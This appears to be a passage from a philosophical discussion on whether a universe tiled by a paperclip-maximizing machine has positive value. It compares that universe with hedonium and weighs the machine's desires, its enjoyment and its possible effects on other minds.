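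Others would let the machine die. One replied that its desires could also go unsatisfied, for example if it wanted paperclips in parts of reality it could never reach. Another participant compared it to a cow that wants to be eaten, and thought that a life spent obsessing about paperclips wasn't worth living even if the machine enjoyed it. This seems to confuse a life we wouldn't want with one that is bad for whoever lives it. But anyone who thinks enjoyment can be worthless when it has the wrong object could also call hedonium's enjoyment worthless.

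Several of the disagreements were about what the machine would do to others. It might stop new life from evolving, which would make it worse than an empty universe where life could start again, but this has no bearing on the worth of the machine's own existence. It might also simulate its ancestors, and if enough of the simulated minds suffered, the paperclip universe would be worth less than 0. Hedonium would then be better than paperclips even to a pluralist who thought bliss on its own was worth nothing, because nobody in it would suffer.
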